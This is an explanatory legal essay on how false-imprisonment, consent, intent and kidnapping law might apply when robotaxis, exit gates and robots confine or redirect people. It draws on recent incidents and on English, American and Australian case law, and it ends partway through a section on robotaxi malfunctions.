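# Legal limits on AI systems that physically detain or redirect people

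## How machines come to hold or move people, and which law applies

On 6 July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, detained two 15-year-olds who officers say had been drinking and shooting water beads from a Waymo self-driving taxi. The company had alerted the police and remotely forced the car into a parking lot, according to ABC News' *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026).

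The law governing such an event is mostly old. False imprisonment, the wrong of confining someone without consent or legal permission, goes back to medieval England. The permissions that excuse it developed around shop detectives, private citizens who caught thieves, and people who restrained someone in danger of hurting themselves. Robotaxis, automatic exit gates and patrol robots now do some of the same things, but nobody wrote these rules with them in mind. Many of these machines are autonomous systems, meaning they sense, decide and act without a person approving each act. Each machine has an operator, the company or person that runs it and sets its rules, and often a separate vendor that built or supplied it.

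### Gates, cars, robots and warnings

The clearest case of a machine holding someone is an exit that stays shut. Coles, one of Australia's two big supermarket chains, began fitting "smart gates" to its self-checkout areas in late 2023 to stop people leaving without paying. Rowley (2025), in *'It's quite a triggering experience': Coles' automatic gates have to go*, describes software that determines whether the next customer to walk out has paid, and a gate that otherwise stays shut until an attendant releases it. One shopper told him that she went in for a Coke, found none cold, and could not leave empty-handed. Rowley is a columnist who wants the gates removed, but a Coles spokesperson confirmed much of his account, saying that the gates open automatically after a purchase and that staff can open them by hand for people who were only browsing.

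The two accounts differ on whom the gate holds. If Rowley is right, it holds people whom the software has marked as not having paid. On Coles's version, it holds everyone who has bought nothing until somebody presses a switch. The second kind of gate involves no suspicion of anyone in particular, which makes it harder for a store to show later that it had grounds to suspect the person it held. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decisions, notes that some customers have reported being "trapped" despite having paid. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *San Francisco stores install exit gates, chain locks to thwart shoplifters* describes similar equipment at some Safeway supermarkets around San Francisco Bay, where self-checkout customers must scan a receipt to get out.

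A vehicle can hold its passengers by stopping, or it can carry them somewhere they did not choose, as in San Mateo. In Austin, Texas, Becky Navarro and her companions say that their Waymo stopped on the MoPac Expressway and left them stuck inside. Waymo says passengers can get out at any time and attributes the trouble to user error, according to IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*. Both accounts could be true if the door would open but traffic made it unsafe to get out. Whether such a door counts as an exit is as much a legal question as a mechanical one.

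Robots with arms can take hold of people. At a university sports meet in Xi'an, China, in April 2026, a humanoid robot in a dance routine turned towards a student and pulled her into a hug. Staff had to separate them, and the student was unhurt. A university employee said the hug was not part of the routine. The vendor, a company founded by alumni, blamed possible interference from drones flying at the venue. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) also quotes a robotics researcher, Gao Huan, who asked why the robot could still reach a person once it had begun to malfunction. *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the incident log kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, classifies the event by its risk of injury. That is reasonable, but it leaves out that the robot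 held the student for a few seconds without her consent.

Blocking someone's path is a less obvious way to detain them than gripping them. In May 2026 robotic security dogs reportedly helped to track and corner two people suspected of breaking into cars at an Atlanta apartment complex. One robot followed the suspects while another alerted the police, who reportedly caught one of them as he fled. Robotics and Automation News (2026) relays a local report that the robots "responded automatically", but other reporting on the company behind them, Undaunted, suggests much less autonomy. Its chief executive, Bryan Dinner, told the Atlanta station WSB-TV that the product is a "security robot that is controlled by humans", and Fox 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments* describes a team that watches the cameras and sends out the dog when something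 looks suspicious. The Atlanta machines are therefore closer to a guard working by remote control than to a robot that chooses whom to corner. Legally, the people watching the cameras would, or at least should, count as remote workers, meaning employees of the operator who can watch and direct the machine from a distance.

Manufacturers are at least advertising more forceful machines. In October 2026 the Chinese firm Unitree released a teaser for a "bodyguard" humanoid, 71 inches tall and about 155 pounds. In the video it scares off a man with a knife in a staged attack and saves a child-sized dummy from a slow car by knocking the dummy hard onto the pavement, but it restrains no real person. Landymore (2026) points out in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* that nobody outside the company knows whether the robot was acting on its own, following a script or being controlled by a human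 pilot.

Some machines keep people out. Another of the Atlanta dogs, filmed as two teenagers looked into parked cars, played the warning "This area is restricted. Move away! Get back!", and WSB-TV reports that the pair ran as it closed in. In 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, drew a public outcry over a security robot that critics saw as a way to drive off homeless people, although the charity said vandalism and theft had fallen after the robot arrived (Fortune, 2017). False imprisonment fits these cases badly, because a person driven away from one place can still go anywhere else. The operator could instead be liable for another wrong, such as assault if the robot advances on a person so that they expect it to strike them. An operator's right to clear a private car park does not extend to the public pavement beside it.

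### Courts have not yet decided such a case

As of early December 2026, no court in the United States or England appears to have ruled on whether an autonomous system unlawfully detained someone. The robot and robotaxi suits reported in the news allege other harms. An Arizona woman is suing a food delivery company, alleging that its robot struck her repeatedly (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*). Daniel Linley, a San Francisco tennis instructor, alleges that a Waymo's trunk would not open and that the car then left without him, taking $1,000 of his equipment (Gazetteer SF, *Waymo drove off with SF tennis instructor's equipment in trunk, suit alleges*).

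The most similar lawsuit, though it doesn't involve detention, comes from a San Francisco doctor named Mohamed. He says that Waymo's software wrongly matched his name to a US government sanctions list and that no employee would override the result. KQED's *Waymo, Alphabet Sued for Bias* reports that he wants a ruling to bar name-matching without human review. A shopper stuck behind a gate with no attendant in sight has much the same complaint, because nobody is there to override the machine.

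There are few rulings partly because the harm is usually small. Being held for two minutes behind a supermarket gate is humiliating but worth very little in damages. An opinion piece from TVO, Ontario's public broadcaster, quotes an interviewee named Chan who thinks stores with receipt gates are exposing themselves to false imprisonment claims, but that most customers lack the time or money to sue a large company. Chan advises customers to comply and decide later. Contracts probably play a part too. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for lawyers who sue the company, notes that Waymo's terms of use, as of March 2026, limited where a rider could bring a claim. Where such terms send a dispute to arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge, the outcome normally sets no precedent. Linley's claim is in small claims court, which sets none either.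 A trial judge may also have decided a gate case in an unpublished decision. The lack of rulings is therefore weak evidence that the practice is lawful.

The first court to face the question will have to reason by analogy, and its choice of analogy could settle the case. The legal scholar Ryan Calo studied more than 200 American cases involving robots and their analogues, and Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) summarises his findings. Judges tended to picture a robot as a "discretionless machine", incapable of spontaneity, and in some cases relied on dictionary definitions that contradicted each other. In one case, a salvage company had found the wreck of the S.S. Central America almost a mile and a half down, too deep for divers, and sent a robot with cameras and mechanical arms. The court held that the company possessed the wreck through the robot, which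 it called "telepossession", because the company had located the wreck, could see it live, had placed a robot close enough to handle things there, and meant to exercise control. The case applies only loosely to detaining people, since a wreck has no liberty to lose, but it shows that a court was willing to treat a machine's hold on something as the hold of the people who sent it.

### Civil wrongs, crimes and the burden of proof

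Without a ruling on machines, lawyers have to start from the ordinary rules, which distinguish torts from crimes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes, and the punishment can be a fine or prison. A person who sues has to show that their account is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

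False imprisonment is both a tort and a crime in many places, including England and California. California's Penal Code defines it as "the unlawful violation of the personal liberty of another", and it can become a felony if the captor uses violence, menace, fraud or deceit. A locked gate could therefore lead to a lawsuit, a prosecution or both, though far more often it leads to neither. An operator acquitted by a jury can still lose the civil case, because the standard of proof is lower.

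Constitutional limits on arrest, such as the Fourth Amendment in the United States, bind the government but generally not a supermarket or a taxi company, so most of the limits on these companies' machines come from private law.

An element is a fact that the person suing must prove to win. In American law, the usual elements of false imprisonment are roughly that the defendant meant to confine someone, that the defendant's act did confine them, and that the person knew of the confinement at the time or was harmed by it. The claim fails if the person consented or if any element is missing, however badly the defendant behaved otherwise.

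A privilege is a legal permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful, and the defendant normally has to prove it. If a shopper proves that a store deliberately kept her behind a gate with no other way out, the store may respond with the shopkeeper's privilege, which allows a merchant to hold a suspected thief briefly to investigate. The store then has to produce the facts that support the privilege. Chan makes a similar point about Ontario, where the store would have to argue that using the self-checkout and having no receipt together make theft reasonably probable.

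When the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. This rule may decide more cases than usual when machines are involved, because the operator has the logs and camera footage, while the person held typically has only their memory. A store that cannot show why its gate stayed shut has not proved reasonable cause, meaning facts that would lead a sensible person in the same position to suspect that particular customer.

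Much of the American list of elements comes from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law (the law that judges build up through decisions) written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not itself law, so a court may adopt, reject or ignore any of its rules, and a statute overrides it. But courts cite it often, and it tends to have the most influence where a state has few decisions of its own, as every state does on this subject.

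The details vary by state and country, sometimes enough to reverse the outcome of a case. In Texas, a person suing for false imprisonment must prove that the detention lacked legal authority, while other states leave it to the defendant to prove that it was authorized. Georgia, where the Atlanta robot dogs patrol, repealed its general law on citizen's arrest (arrest by a private person, who then hands the suspect to the police) in 2021. It kept only narrower powers to detain, including for shops. England has no separate shopkeeper's privilege, so store detectives there rely mainly on the power of arrest that any member of the public has. The rules discussed below come mostly from United States law, then from English law, with other countries included where their law differs in a useful way.

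### The order of the questions

A lawyer, operator or judge looking at one detention by a machine has five questions to answer:

1. Was the person confined, and did they agree to it?
2. Whose act was the confinement, and did anyone intend it?
3. Does a permission cover it, such as the shopkeeper's privilege, citizen's arrest, or the rules on holding someone for safety?
4. Does that permission still apply when a machine does the holding?
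5. Which statutes and safety rules apply whatever the other answers are?

Taking the questions in this order saves work, because without confinement a claim of false imprisonment fails whether or not the operator had permission or good reason to suspect the person. The teenagers in Atlanta probably weren't confined by the warning, since they could run wherever they liked. The San Mateo riders may not have been confined either, if the police are right that they could get out. The Xi'an hug was confinement under the American rules, but a claim would probably fail on intent. If the robot malfunctioned, nobody intended to hold the student, and her better claim would be for negligence. The Coles gate gets past both questions because the store chose to install a barrier that stays shut, so the hard questions there are about permission.

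The person suing must prove every element of the claim, so the operator can win at that stage by defeating just one. If the person proves them all, the operator needs only one permission but must satisfy all of its conditions. Having a good reason is usually only one of them. A store with strong grounds for suspicion still loses if it holds the customer for too long, and a citizen's arrest that began properly can become unlawful if nobody hands the person over to the police.

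The fifth question is separate from the others, so an operator that wins on the first must still consider it. For example, an exit gate can violate a fire code even if it doesn't confine anyone in the legal sense.

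## Was the person confined, and did they agree to it?

Most arguments about confinement are about whether the person could have left and knew they could. American courts usually start from section 35 of the *Restatement 2d on Torts* (1965). Under section 35, a defendant is liable for false imprisonment if he acts intending to confine someone "within boundaries fixed by the actor", his act directly or indirectly confines that person, and the person "is conscious of the confinement or is harmed by it".

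Under sections 36 to 42, confinement must be complete, and a defendant can cause it through physical barriers, physical force, a threat of force, other duress, or a claim of legal authority.

The Third Restatement's volume on intentional torts came out in April 2026, and the full series will supersede the Second Restatement once it is complete, according to the American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026). The 2018 draft, printed on the institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, keeps the old structure but changes some wording that matters for machines. Under the draft, a barrier is enough if it stops a person from leaving or appears to, so long as the person is unaware of "a readily available and safe means of exit". A supermarket gate that looks locked but would open at a push could therefore confine a shopper. She would probably win under the Second Restatement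 too, by showing that she did not know the gate would open, so on this point the draft mostly makes the old rule clearer.

### One blocked route

The line between confining someone and blocking their way comes from *Bird v Jones* (1845), a Queen's Bench case. A bridge company had fenced off part of the footway on Hammersmith Bridge and was selling seats there to watch a boat race. Bird, who wanted to walk along the footway, climbed over the fence. The company's clerk posted two policemen to stop him going further, and someone told him he could go back and cross by the carriageway. He refused, stood there for about half an hour, tried to force his way through and was taken into custody.

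Three of the four judges held that the half hour was not imprisonment. Justice Coleridge thought that calling it one would "confound partial obstruction and disturbance with total obstruction and detention". He wrote that residents would be prisoners if someone walled up both ends of their street overnight, but not if someone walled up only one end and stationed armed men there. On this view, even an unlawful blockade backed by force is not imprisonment if people can walk away in another direction.

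Lord Denman, the Chief Justice, dissented, asking whether a man locked in a room is free because he might get out through a window or by wading through water. He also doubted that Bird could really have gone the other way, since the people who had stopped him once could have stopped him again. Later law largely addresses his concern. Under section 36 of the Second Restatement, an escape route defeats a claim only if it is reasonable and the person knows of it.

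An Australian court applied the same test in *McFadzean and Others v Construction Forestry Mining and Energy Union and Others* (2007), where a union had picketed a camp of anti-logging protesters to keep them in. The judges held that the protesters were not imprisoned because they could have left along a track through the bush. They did not accept that the chance to ask the police for an escort also gave the protesters a way out, because it made them no less confined until they asked. The court also thought that the protesters had their own reasons for staying. According to *Mcfadzean v CFMEU [2007]*, a summary of the case, the court described the essence of the wrong as compelling a person to stay somewhere against their will.

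The rule about known exits matters a lot for machines, because a machine's exits are often unfamiliar. Suppose a robotaxi's doors fail to open electronically but have a manual release under a flap. To the engineers, the rider can leave at any time. Legally she is confined unless she knows about the flap, and a label next to it could decide the case. Knowing about a door is still not enough if using it is dangerous. On the Austin expressway where Becky Navarro's Waymo stopped, a door that opened into fast traffic would hardly be a safe means of exit, even if it worked perfectly. (She would still have to show that somebody meant to keep her there.)

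Whether a robot confines someone by blocking their path depends on the layout. If a robot dog stands at one end of an alley and the other end is open, its operator has blocked only one direction, as the bridge company did. If the alley is a dead end, the robot confines the person unless they could easily and safely step around it. Similarly, a care robot confines a resident if it blocks the only door of his bedroom, but not if it blocks one corridor and he can use the others.

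A person can also be confined without a wall or lock, as in *Whittaker v. Sanford* (1912), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine. Florence Whittaker had left a religious sect in Jaffa and wanted to go home to America. The sect's leader, Sanford, persuaded her to sail on his yacht by promising that she would be free as soon as they reached port. The yacht arrived in Maine in May 1910, and for almost a month he refused her a boat to go ashore for good. She went shopping, visited a bank and had a picnic on an island, but always with her husband, who was still a minister of the sect. The court upheld the finding of false imprisonment. Justice Savage wrote that "the boat is the key," and treated Sanford's refusal to provide it as equivalent to locking her in.

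His promise was important because a person who finds someone on an island has no general duty to lend them a boat, but Sanford had brought her there on the understanding that he would let her off. A company that takes people into a vehicle or through a one-way gate is in much the same position as Sanford. It has created the need for a way out and controls the only one, so it can confine people by doing nothing.

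The case also helps when nobody admits to being in charge, a problem riders and shoppers will recognise. Sanford said the decision was up to Whittaker's husband, who said they would have to see Sanford. Whittaker never asked the captain for a boat in Maine, although the ship's officers testified that they could have provided one. The court thought she had reasonably believed it was useless to ask. A rider passed between an app, a remote worker and a recorded message could make the same argument. But if she never pressed a help button that would have released her at once, a jury might well think she had a way out.

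The court thought $1,100 was too much, given that she had gone on a family picnic during her confinement, and it ordered a new trial unless she accepted $500.

### Threats and claims of authority

A person who could physically walk away may still be confined if they stay because of a threat. The draft Third Restatement includes cases where the person submits to an express or implied threat of immediate physical force or restraint. If a humanoid guard steps in front of a shopper and raises an arm when she moves, that could easily be enough. A message warning a passenger that she will lose her account if she gets out of the car probably would not be, since it threatens no force. The judge in *Whittaker* likewise told the jury that moral influence alone did not count.

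Some other pressures do count as confinement, and the usual example is keeping a person's property. In Griffin v. Clark (1935), an Idaho court held that men who took a woman's bag to make her ride with them had falsely imprisoned her. A robotaxi could do something similar by keeping the rider's luggage shut in the trunk until the police arrive, since she could leave only by abandoning her things.

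The new Restatement goes furthest on claims of legal authority. Jonathan Cardi, one of the two law professors who drafted it, told the American Law Institute that its definition of confinement is "broader" because it includes confinement "by the mere assertion of legal authority". According to the draft comments, reproduced in the ALI Adviser's *Confinement by Assertion of Legal Authority*, a person who submits to someone claiming the right to hold them is confined if they believe they may have a duty to comply, or that refusing could bring legal or physical trouble. They don't have to believe the claim is genuine. The drafters reason that people should not have to risk a fight, or a charge of resisting arrest, to keep their right to sue.

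A threat from someone with real authority can be enough to imprison a person. In Australia, Queensland police told a driver named Walker to wait at the roadside for a tow truck or face arrest, although he had explained that his father was critically ill in hospital. The appeal court gave him judgment for false imprisonment in 2020, according to Queensland Judgments. The UK Supreme Court went further the same year in the case of a man named Jalloh, whom the Home Office had put under a night curfew with an electronic tag. He could open his front door at any time and sometimes broke the curfew, but the court held that he was imprisoned while he obeyed it, because he did so under threat of a fine or prison.

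Both of those cases involved the state, and it is less clear when a machine can claim authority for a private company. Under the draft comments, it matters whether the actor can assert legal authority and whether its words and conduct amounted to doing so. Actors other than the police can qualify. If a remote worker tells riders over the car's speaker that they must stay inside until officers arrive, that looks like a person asserting authority remotely. A recorded "please remain in the vehicle" is a weaker example. In its rider rules, Waymo asks passengers in an emergency to follow instructions from the screen or support staff and to stay in the car unless they urgently need to get out, so a rider who hears that recording may stay because she thinks there is a hazard outside. A patrol robot with flashing blue lights that announces "You are being detained" is a much stronger example, even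 if the claim has no legal basis.

### Whether the person has to know

English and American law differ on whether a person must know they are confined. In Meering v Grahame-White Aviation (1919), a company's security men brought an employee to its offices for questioning about a theft and waited outside the room, ready to stop him if he tried to leave. The Court of Appeal held that he was imprisoned even though he didn't know this, and Lord Justice Atkin said that a person could be imprisoned while asleep, drunk or unconscious. The House of Lords agreed in Murray v Ministry of Defence (1988), where soldiers kept a woman in her house in Northern Ireland for half an hour before formally arresting her. The Lords added that someone who neither knew of the detention nor suffered harm could normally expect only nominal damages, a token sum.

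Under the Second Restatement, a person who did not know he was confined has no claim unless the confinement harmed him. For example, a passenger might fall asleep in a robotaxi, which then locks its doors and drives to a depot while staff try to identify him. If he wakes after the doors have opened again, he has an American claim only if he suffered some harm, such as missing a dose of insulin. In England he has a claim even without harm, though it would hardly be worth bringing. The English rule may become more important as machines record more, because a vehicle's log can show that a door was locked even if the person inside never tried it.

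### Redirecting people, and carrying them off

Robots often redirect people without confining them, as when a patrol robot blocks a path or a robotaxi lets its rider out a block early because a street is closed. Under section 36 of the Second Restatement, intentionally preventing someone from going in one direction is not false imprisonment, even if they had a right to go that way. They may have another claim, though: Justice Patteson, in the majority in *Bird v Jones*, thought that Bird could sue over the blocked right of way, or for assault if someone threatened him.

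Patteson also accepted that forcing a man to go in a particular direction may be imprisonment. Coleridge, in the same case, observed that a prison "may itself be moveable or fixed". A moving vehicle is an example, because its passenger must go where it goes or be injured getting out. A Queensland court found imprisonment in Burton v Davies (1953), where the car door was unlocked but the driver went too fast for his passenger to get out.

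*Hicks v Young* (2015), a High Court case, is the nearest modern parallel to a robotaxi that takes its passenger somewhere else. Michael Young, a taxi driver in Bath, drove Kristopher Hicks and his girlfriend home. She got out first, and Young, wrongly suspecting that the pair meant to run off without paying, drove away with Hicks still in the back. He later admitted he had wanted to teach Hicks a lesson by taking him back to the taxi rank, a couple of miles away. After about three-quarters of a mile, Hicks jumped out while the taxi was going more than 20 miles an hour and suffered a severe brain injury.

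Young had several arguments that an operator might also try. The doors were not locked, since the locking system worked only now and then. The taxi had already passed two junctions where it must have slowed to walking pace. He had told Hicks "you can do what you want". His lawyers argued that Hicks had silently agreed to go back to the rank, and that a couple of minutes was too trivial to count. Mr Justice Edis rejected these arguments. He wrote that Hicks "could not have made his lack of consent any plainer" than by jumping, and called the episode "an abduction". Counsel reports that Hicks recovered half of his damages because the judge thought jumping at that speed was careless.

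American courts treat car rides in much the same way. In Noguchi v. Nakamura (1982), a Hawaiian case, a woman sued over a ride with a man she had been dating. The trial judge threw out her false imprisonment claim, but the appeals court reversed that decision. The appeals court's opinion appears in CALI's teaching text *False Imprisonment*.

Carrying someone off can also be a crime, and whether it counts as kidnapping depends heavily on the jurisdiction. California's Penal Code section 207 applies to someone who uses force or fear to take or hold a person and move them to another county or another part of the same county. The distance must be substantial, and since People v. Martinez (1999) juries can also consider whether the movement put the victim in more danger. This basic form of the crime doesn't require a ransom demand or other sinister purpose. A prosecutor would still have to show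 force or fear, which is difficult when a car has simply changed course. Without force or fear, the lesser crime of false imprisonment is the likelier charge.

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures in 1962, defines kidnapping more narrowly. The kidnapper must move the victim a substantial distance or hold them in isolation for a substantial period. The purpose must be ransom or hostage-taking, helping with a felony or the escape afterwards, injuring or terrorising someone, or interfering with government. A company that drives a suspected vandal to the police has none of these purposes. It is more exposed to the Code's misdemeanour of false imprisonment, which applies to anyone who "knowingly restrains another unlawfully so as to interfere substantially with his liberty". The offence becomes felonious restraint if the person is exposed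 to a risk of serious injury, as they might be in a car stopped on an expressway.

Many states have versions of these offences called unlawful restraint. Texas defines restraint as restricting someone's movements without consent, in a way that substantially interferes with their liberty, by confining them or moving them from one place to another. That wording covers a car that takes its passenger to the wrong place. In England, kidnapping means taking someone away by force or fraud, without their consent or a lawful excuse. The offence doesn't require any particular distance or purpose.

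### What people agree to when they get in

The American Law Institute's draft contents for the Third Restatement list "absence of consent" as a requirement of the tort itself, so the person suing has to show that they did not consent. This is usually easy, for example if they hammered on a locked door. It is harder if they agreed to something beforehand, by buying a ticket or walking past a sign.

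An old ferry case, *Robinson v Balmain New Ferry* (1910), also known as *Robertson v The Balmain New Ferry Company Ltd*, favours operators. A Sydney ferry company charged a penny at the turnstile on its wharf, and a notice above the entrance stated the charge, according to the High Court of Australia's decision in *The Balmain New Ferry Company Limited v Robertson* (1906). A man who had gone in to catch a ferry changed his mind and refused to pay another penny to get out, and the company's staff stopped him at the turnstile. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Australia, held that this was not imprisonment, because he had agreed to the terms and could have left by ferry.

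In Herd v Weardale Steel, Coal and Coke (1915), a miner who had gone down a pit for a shift refused to do work he thought was dangerous and asked to come up early. His employers made him wait for about twenty minutes after a lift was free. The House of Lords held that he had gone down voluntarily on terms that entitled him to come up at the end of the shift, and that his employers did not imprison him by sticking to those terms. Viscount Haldane compared him to a passenger on an express train, who can't demand to be let out just because the train has stopped at a signal.

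A robotaxi company could use Haldane's train to argue that a rider who got in voluntarily has no right to insist on being let out exactly where the car has stopped, if that place is inconvenient. American law gives this argument some support. In Abourezk v. New York Airlines (1990), a federal appeals court rejected the claim of a former senator whose pilot had refused to take a delayed plane back to the gate.

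The comparison is limited because the train, the plane and the mine were all still doing what the person had signed up for. A rider who agrees to go home has not agreed to go to a police station, and Hicks had already reached his front door when his driver set off again. An Irish judge who followed *Herd* limited it to the lawful use of powers that the contract gives, with "no excess or anything of that kind" (quoted in legalblog.ie's *Kidnapping & Abduction*). He thought it might not cover leaving a trapped person without help they needed to survive. English law also has a much older rule that debts don't justify detention. In *Sunbolf v Alford* (1838), the court held that an innkeeper could not hold a guest for his unpaid bill. That rule did not apply to the ferry company's penny because it was a small and reasonable price for using the turnstile. The court in that case is unlikely to have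 said the same about a fee of fifty pounds.

Under the Second Restatement, a person can generally end their consent by withdrawing it, unless a contract has made it irrevocable or its terms allow the conduct to continue for a while. If a passenger changes her mind, the vehicle probably must let her out at the next reasonable place, though it need not brake in the middle of a freeway. If it passes one safe stopping place after another, her agreement to the journey becomes a weak defense to a claim of false imprisonment.

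Consent obtained by lying is often invalid, depending on the lie. Under the Second Restatement, consent doesn't count if the defendant knew of, or caused, a substantial mistake about the nature of what the person was agreeing to. A lie about a side issue usually doesn't invalidate consent. English courts have been strict about cars. In R v Cort (2004), the Court of Appeal upheld kidnapping convictions against a man who had offered women lifts after falsely telling them that their bus had broken down. California's Supreme Court, by contrast, has held that fraud alone is not enough for ordinary kidnapping, so a prosecutor there would have to charge false imprisonment instead.

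Suppose a robotaxi's screen reads "rerouting around traffic" while the car is on its way to meet the police. The rider's consent to a detour does not cover this, so the operator cannot use it as a defence. But while she believes the message, she does not know that she is being held, so under section 35 her American claim may not begin until she finds out. English law does not have this limit, because a person can be falsely imprisoned there without knowing it.

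A child's consent depends on whether she understood what she was agreeing to. A fifteen-year-old can usually consent to a taxi ride, but it is much less clear that she can consent to being locked in. A parent can ordinarily keep a child at home without imprisoning her, but a company does not acquire that permission by driving her somewhere. Waymo requires riders to be 18 to travel alone, except in the Phoenix area, where teenagers aged 14 to 17 can have an account linked to a parent's and bring up to three guests aged 14 or over. Those guests may never have opened the app or accepted its terms, so the company would struggle to show that they or their parents had agreed to let it hold them.

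Terms authorise only what they cover. Waymo's published rider rules let the company charge for damage and close accounts, and they require riders to keep their seat belts on, but they don't mention keeping a rider in the car against her will. A company could write such a clause, but a judge would probably read it narrowly and might refuse to enforce it against a consumer as unfair. A clause allowing the car to pull over and end the ride is much less likely to cause trouble, because the rider is free to leave.

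### The receipt gate

An exit gate that opens only when someone scans a receipt is a good test of these rules, partly because such gates already exist and small changes in the facts can reverse the answer. Suppose a man goes into a supermarket for batteries, finds none, and reaches the exit with nothing to scan. There is no sign, no other way out and no attendant in sight. After ten minutes a passing employee opens the gate. The man was confined because the boundary was complete and he knew it, and he had not agreed to it. The store would then need a permission that covers holding him.

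A member of staff changes this only if she will let him out. If she stands beside the gate and opens it for anyone who asks, he has an easy way out and is not confined, provided he knows he can ask. If he has to go looking for her, the bush-camp case suggests that he is confined until he finds her, and the same is true if she is there but nobody has told her how to open the gate. If she refuses to open it until he empties his bag, her presence weakens the store's legal position. *Consumer Protection and Consumer Purchases*, an American legal guide for consumers, warns that a receipt checker who stops someone with a right to leave may give them a claim for false imprisonment. If she tells him to wait for security, she is also claiming the authority to keep him there.

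A second exit usually defeats the claim if the shopper can see it and use it. One commenter on Slashdot's *You Can't Leave Unless You Buy Something* describes a Safeway whose receipt gate blocks only half of the exit, and says "You'd have to be an exceptionally compliant person to feel trapped." On those facts the commenter is probably right. By contrast, displays block the back doors of the Safeway in San Francisco's Castro district and leave one way in and out, according to KTVU's *New safety measures, barriers at Castro Safeway*. An emergency exit with an alarm is harder to classify. It opens and is safe to use, but an ordinary shopper may think he isn't allowed to use it, and might reasonably fear that the alarm will bring a guard. A store that wants to rely on that door would do well to put up a sign inviting people to use it. The shopper doesn't have to climb over the gate either, just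 as Lord Denman's prisoner didn't have to use the window.

A posted notice helps a store much more against a customer who has paid than against one who has bought nothing. Retail Gazette's *As shoplifting soars, will self-checkout barriers become the norm?* describes a big orange sign next to the queue at a Sainsbury's in London, explaining how the receipt scanner worked, while Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury’s faces criticism as customers made to scan receipts at store exits* quotes a customer complaining of "no warning, no instore signage". Where there is a sign, a customer who has paid knew about the gate before he used the checkout, and he can scan his receipt in a second, so if he refuses on principle he is in the position of the man who would not pay the penny. The man without batteries has no receipt. A sign telling him to scan one does not describe anything he can do, and reading it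 is not an agreement to stay until somebody notices him. If the store posted a notice that he could see before he went in, telling him how to get out if he bought nothing, and the method worked, he would probably have no claim, mainly because he would know the way out.

A delay of thirty seconds is the hardest variation. Justice Patteson described imprisonment as total restraint "for however short a time", and in *Hicks v Young* a drive of a couple of minutes was long enough. An early version of the Restatement, which *The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Torts* by Russell compared with Kentucky's decisions, required confinement for "any appreciable time", and thirty seconds behind a gate may not be long enough. Shoppers also accept some ordinary waiting, such as for a lift door or a customer ahead of them. A court would therefore probably find either no confinement or one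 that merits only token damages, and no sensible prosecutor would call it a substantial interference with liberty. Those arguments mostly fail at ten minutes, or sooner if the man has called for help and the store has ignored him.

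## Whose act was it, and was it intended?

False imprisonment requires that the defendant meant to confine the person, so someone can be completely confined and still have no claim. When a machine did the confining, it can be hard to say whose intention counts, or whether anyone intended the confinement.

### What the captor has to intend

In American law, a defendant intends to confine someone if that is his purpose or if he knows that confinement is substantially certain to result from what he does. Under a comment to section 35 of the Restatement, reprinted in LSU Law's *Intentional Torts*, knowingly risking someone's confinement is not enough, even if the risk is so high that taking it would be reckless if it threatened physical injury.

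A defendant doesn't need to feel any ill will. In New Jersey Courts' *False Imprisonment (False Arrest)* (1989), a set of model jury instructions, the notes for judges explain that a defendant may be liable even if he honestly believed that the arrest was justified or that he was acting for the person's own good. He also doesn't need to know whom he is holding. If a store sets its gate to stay shut for everyone its software marks as not having paid, it intends to confine all of those people, including customers who paid but were marked by mistake. The mistake may matter when the store tries to prove a privilege, but it doesn't remove the intent.

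If nobody had the required intent, the person's claim is normally for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and requires real harm. The Restatement's example is a shopkeeper who sends someone into a cold-storage vault just before closing time, forgets about him and locks the door. If the shopkeeper remembers within moments and lets him out, the shopkeeper is not liable. If the shopkeeper remembers only after getting home, and the man develops pneumonia, the shopkeeper is liable for the illness. According to the comment, the law protects the bare wish to choose where one is only against deliberate interference. So a shopper trapped for ten minutes by a jammed exit gate usually has no tort claim if she leaves annoyed but unhurt.

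A company that sells a million robotaxi rides is practically certain that a few riders will get stuck, but that knowledge probably doesn't count as intent. A comment to the Third Restatement's general definition of intent recommends limiting intent based on knowledge to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in one place. Without that limit, lift manufacturers would also be intentional wrongdoers, since they know that some passengers will get stuck.

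English law may require less. In the Court of Appeal case *Prison Officers Association v Iqbal* (2009), prison officers went on an unlawful one-day strike, and a prisoner, Mohammed Iqbal, spent the day locked in his cell instead of cleaning, exercising and phoning his mother. He sued the officers' union for false imprisonment and lost by two judges to one. Lady Justice Smith, in the majority, wrote that a claimant must show an intention to deprive him of his liberty. A security guard who locks an office, believing that its occupant has gone home, may be negligent but has not falsely imprisoned anyone. But she thought that a defendant who realises that confinement is the likely result and carries on regardless meets this requirement, and that the strikers had met it.

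"Likely" is a lower standard than "substantially certain". If an engineer tells a store manager that the exit gate will probably jam that evening and the manager uses it anyway, the manager might have the intent Lady Justice Smith described but not the intent the Restatement requires. But her view has limited weight, because the other judge in the majority relied on different grounds and Iqbal lost whichever test applied.

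### Two robotaxi malfunctions

In May 2026 Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a Waymo ride along Highway 101 to San Francisco when the car reached a construction zone. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo", until the robotaxi took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade says he and his fiancé feared for their lives.

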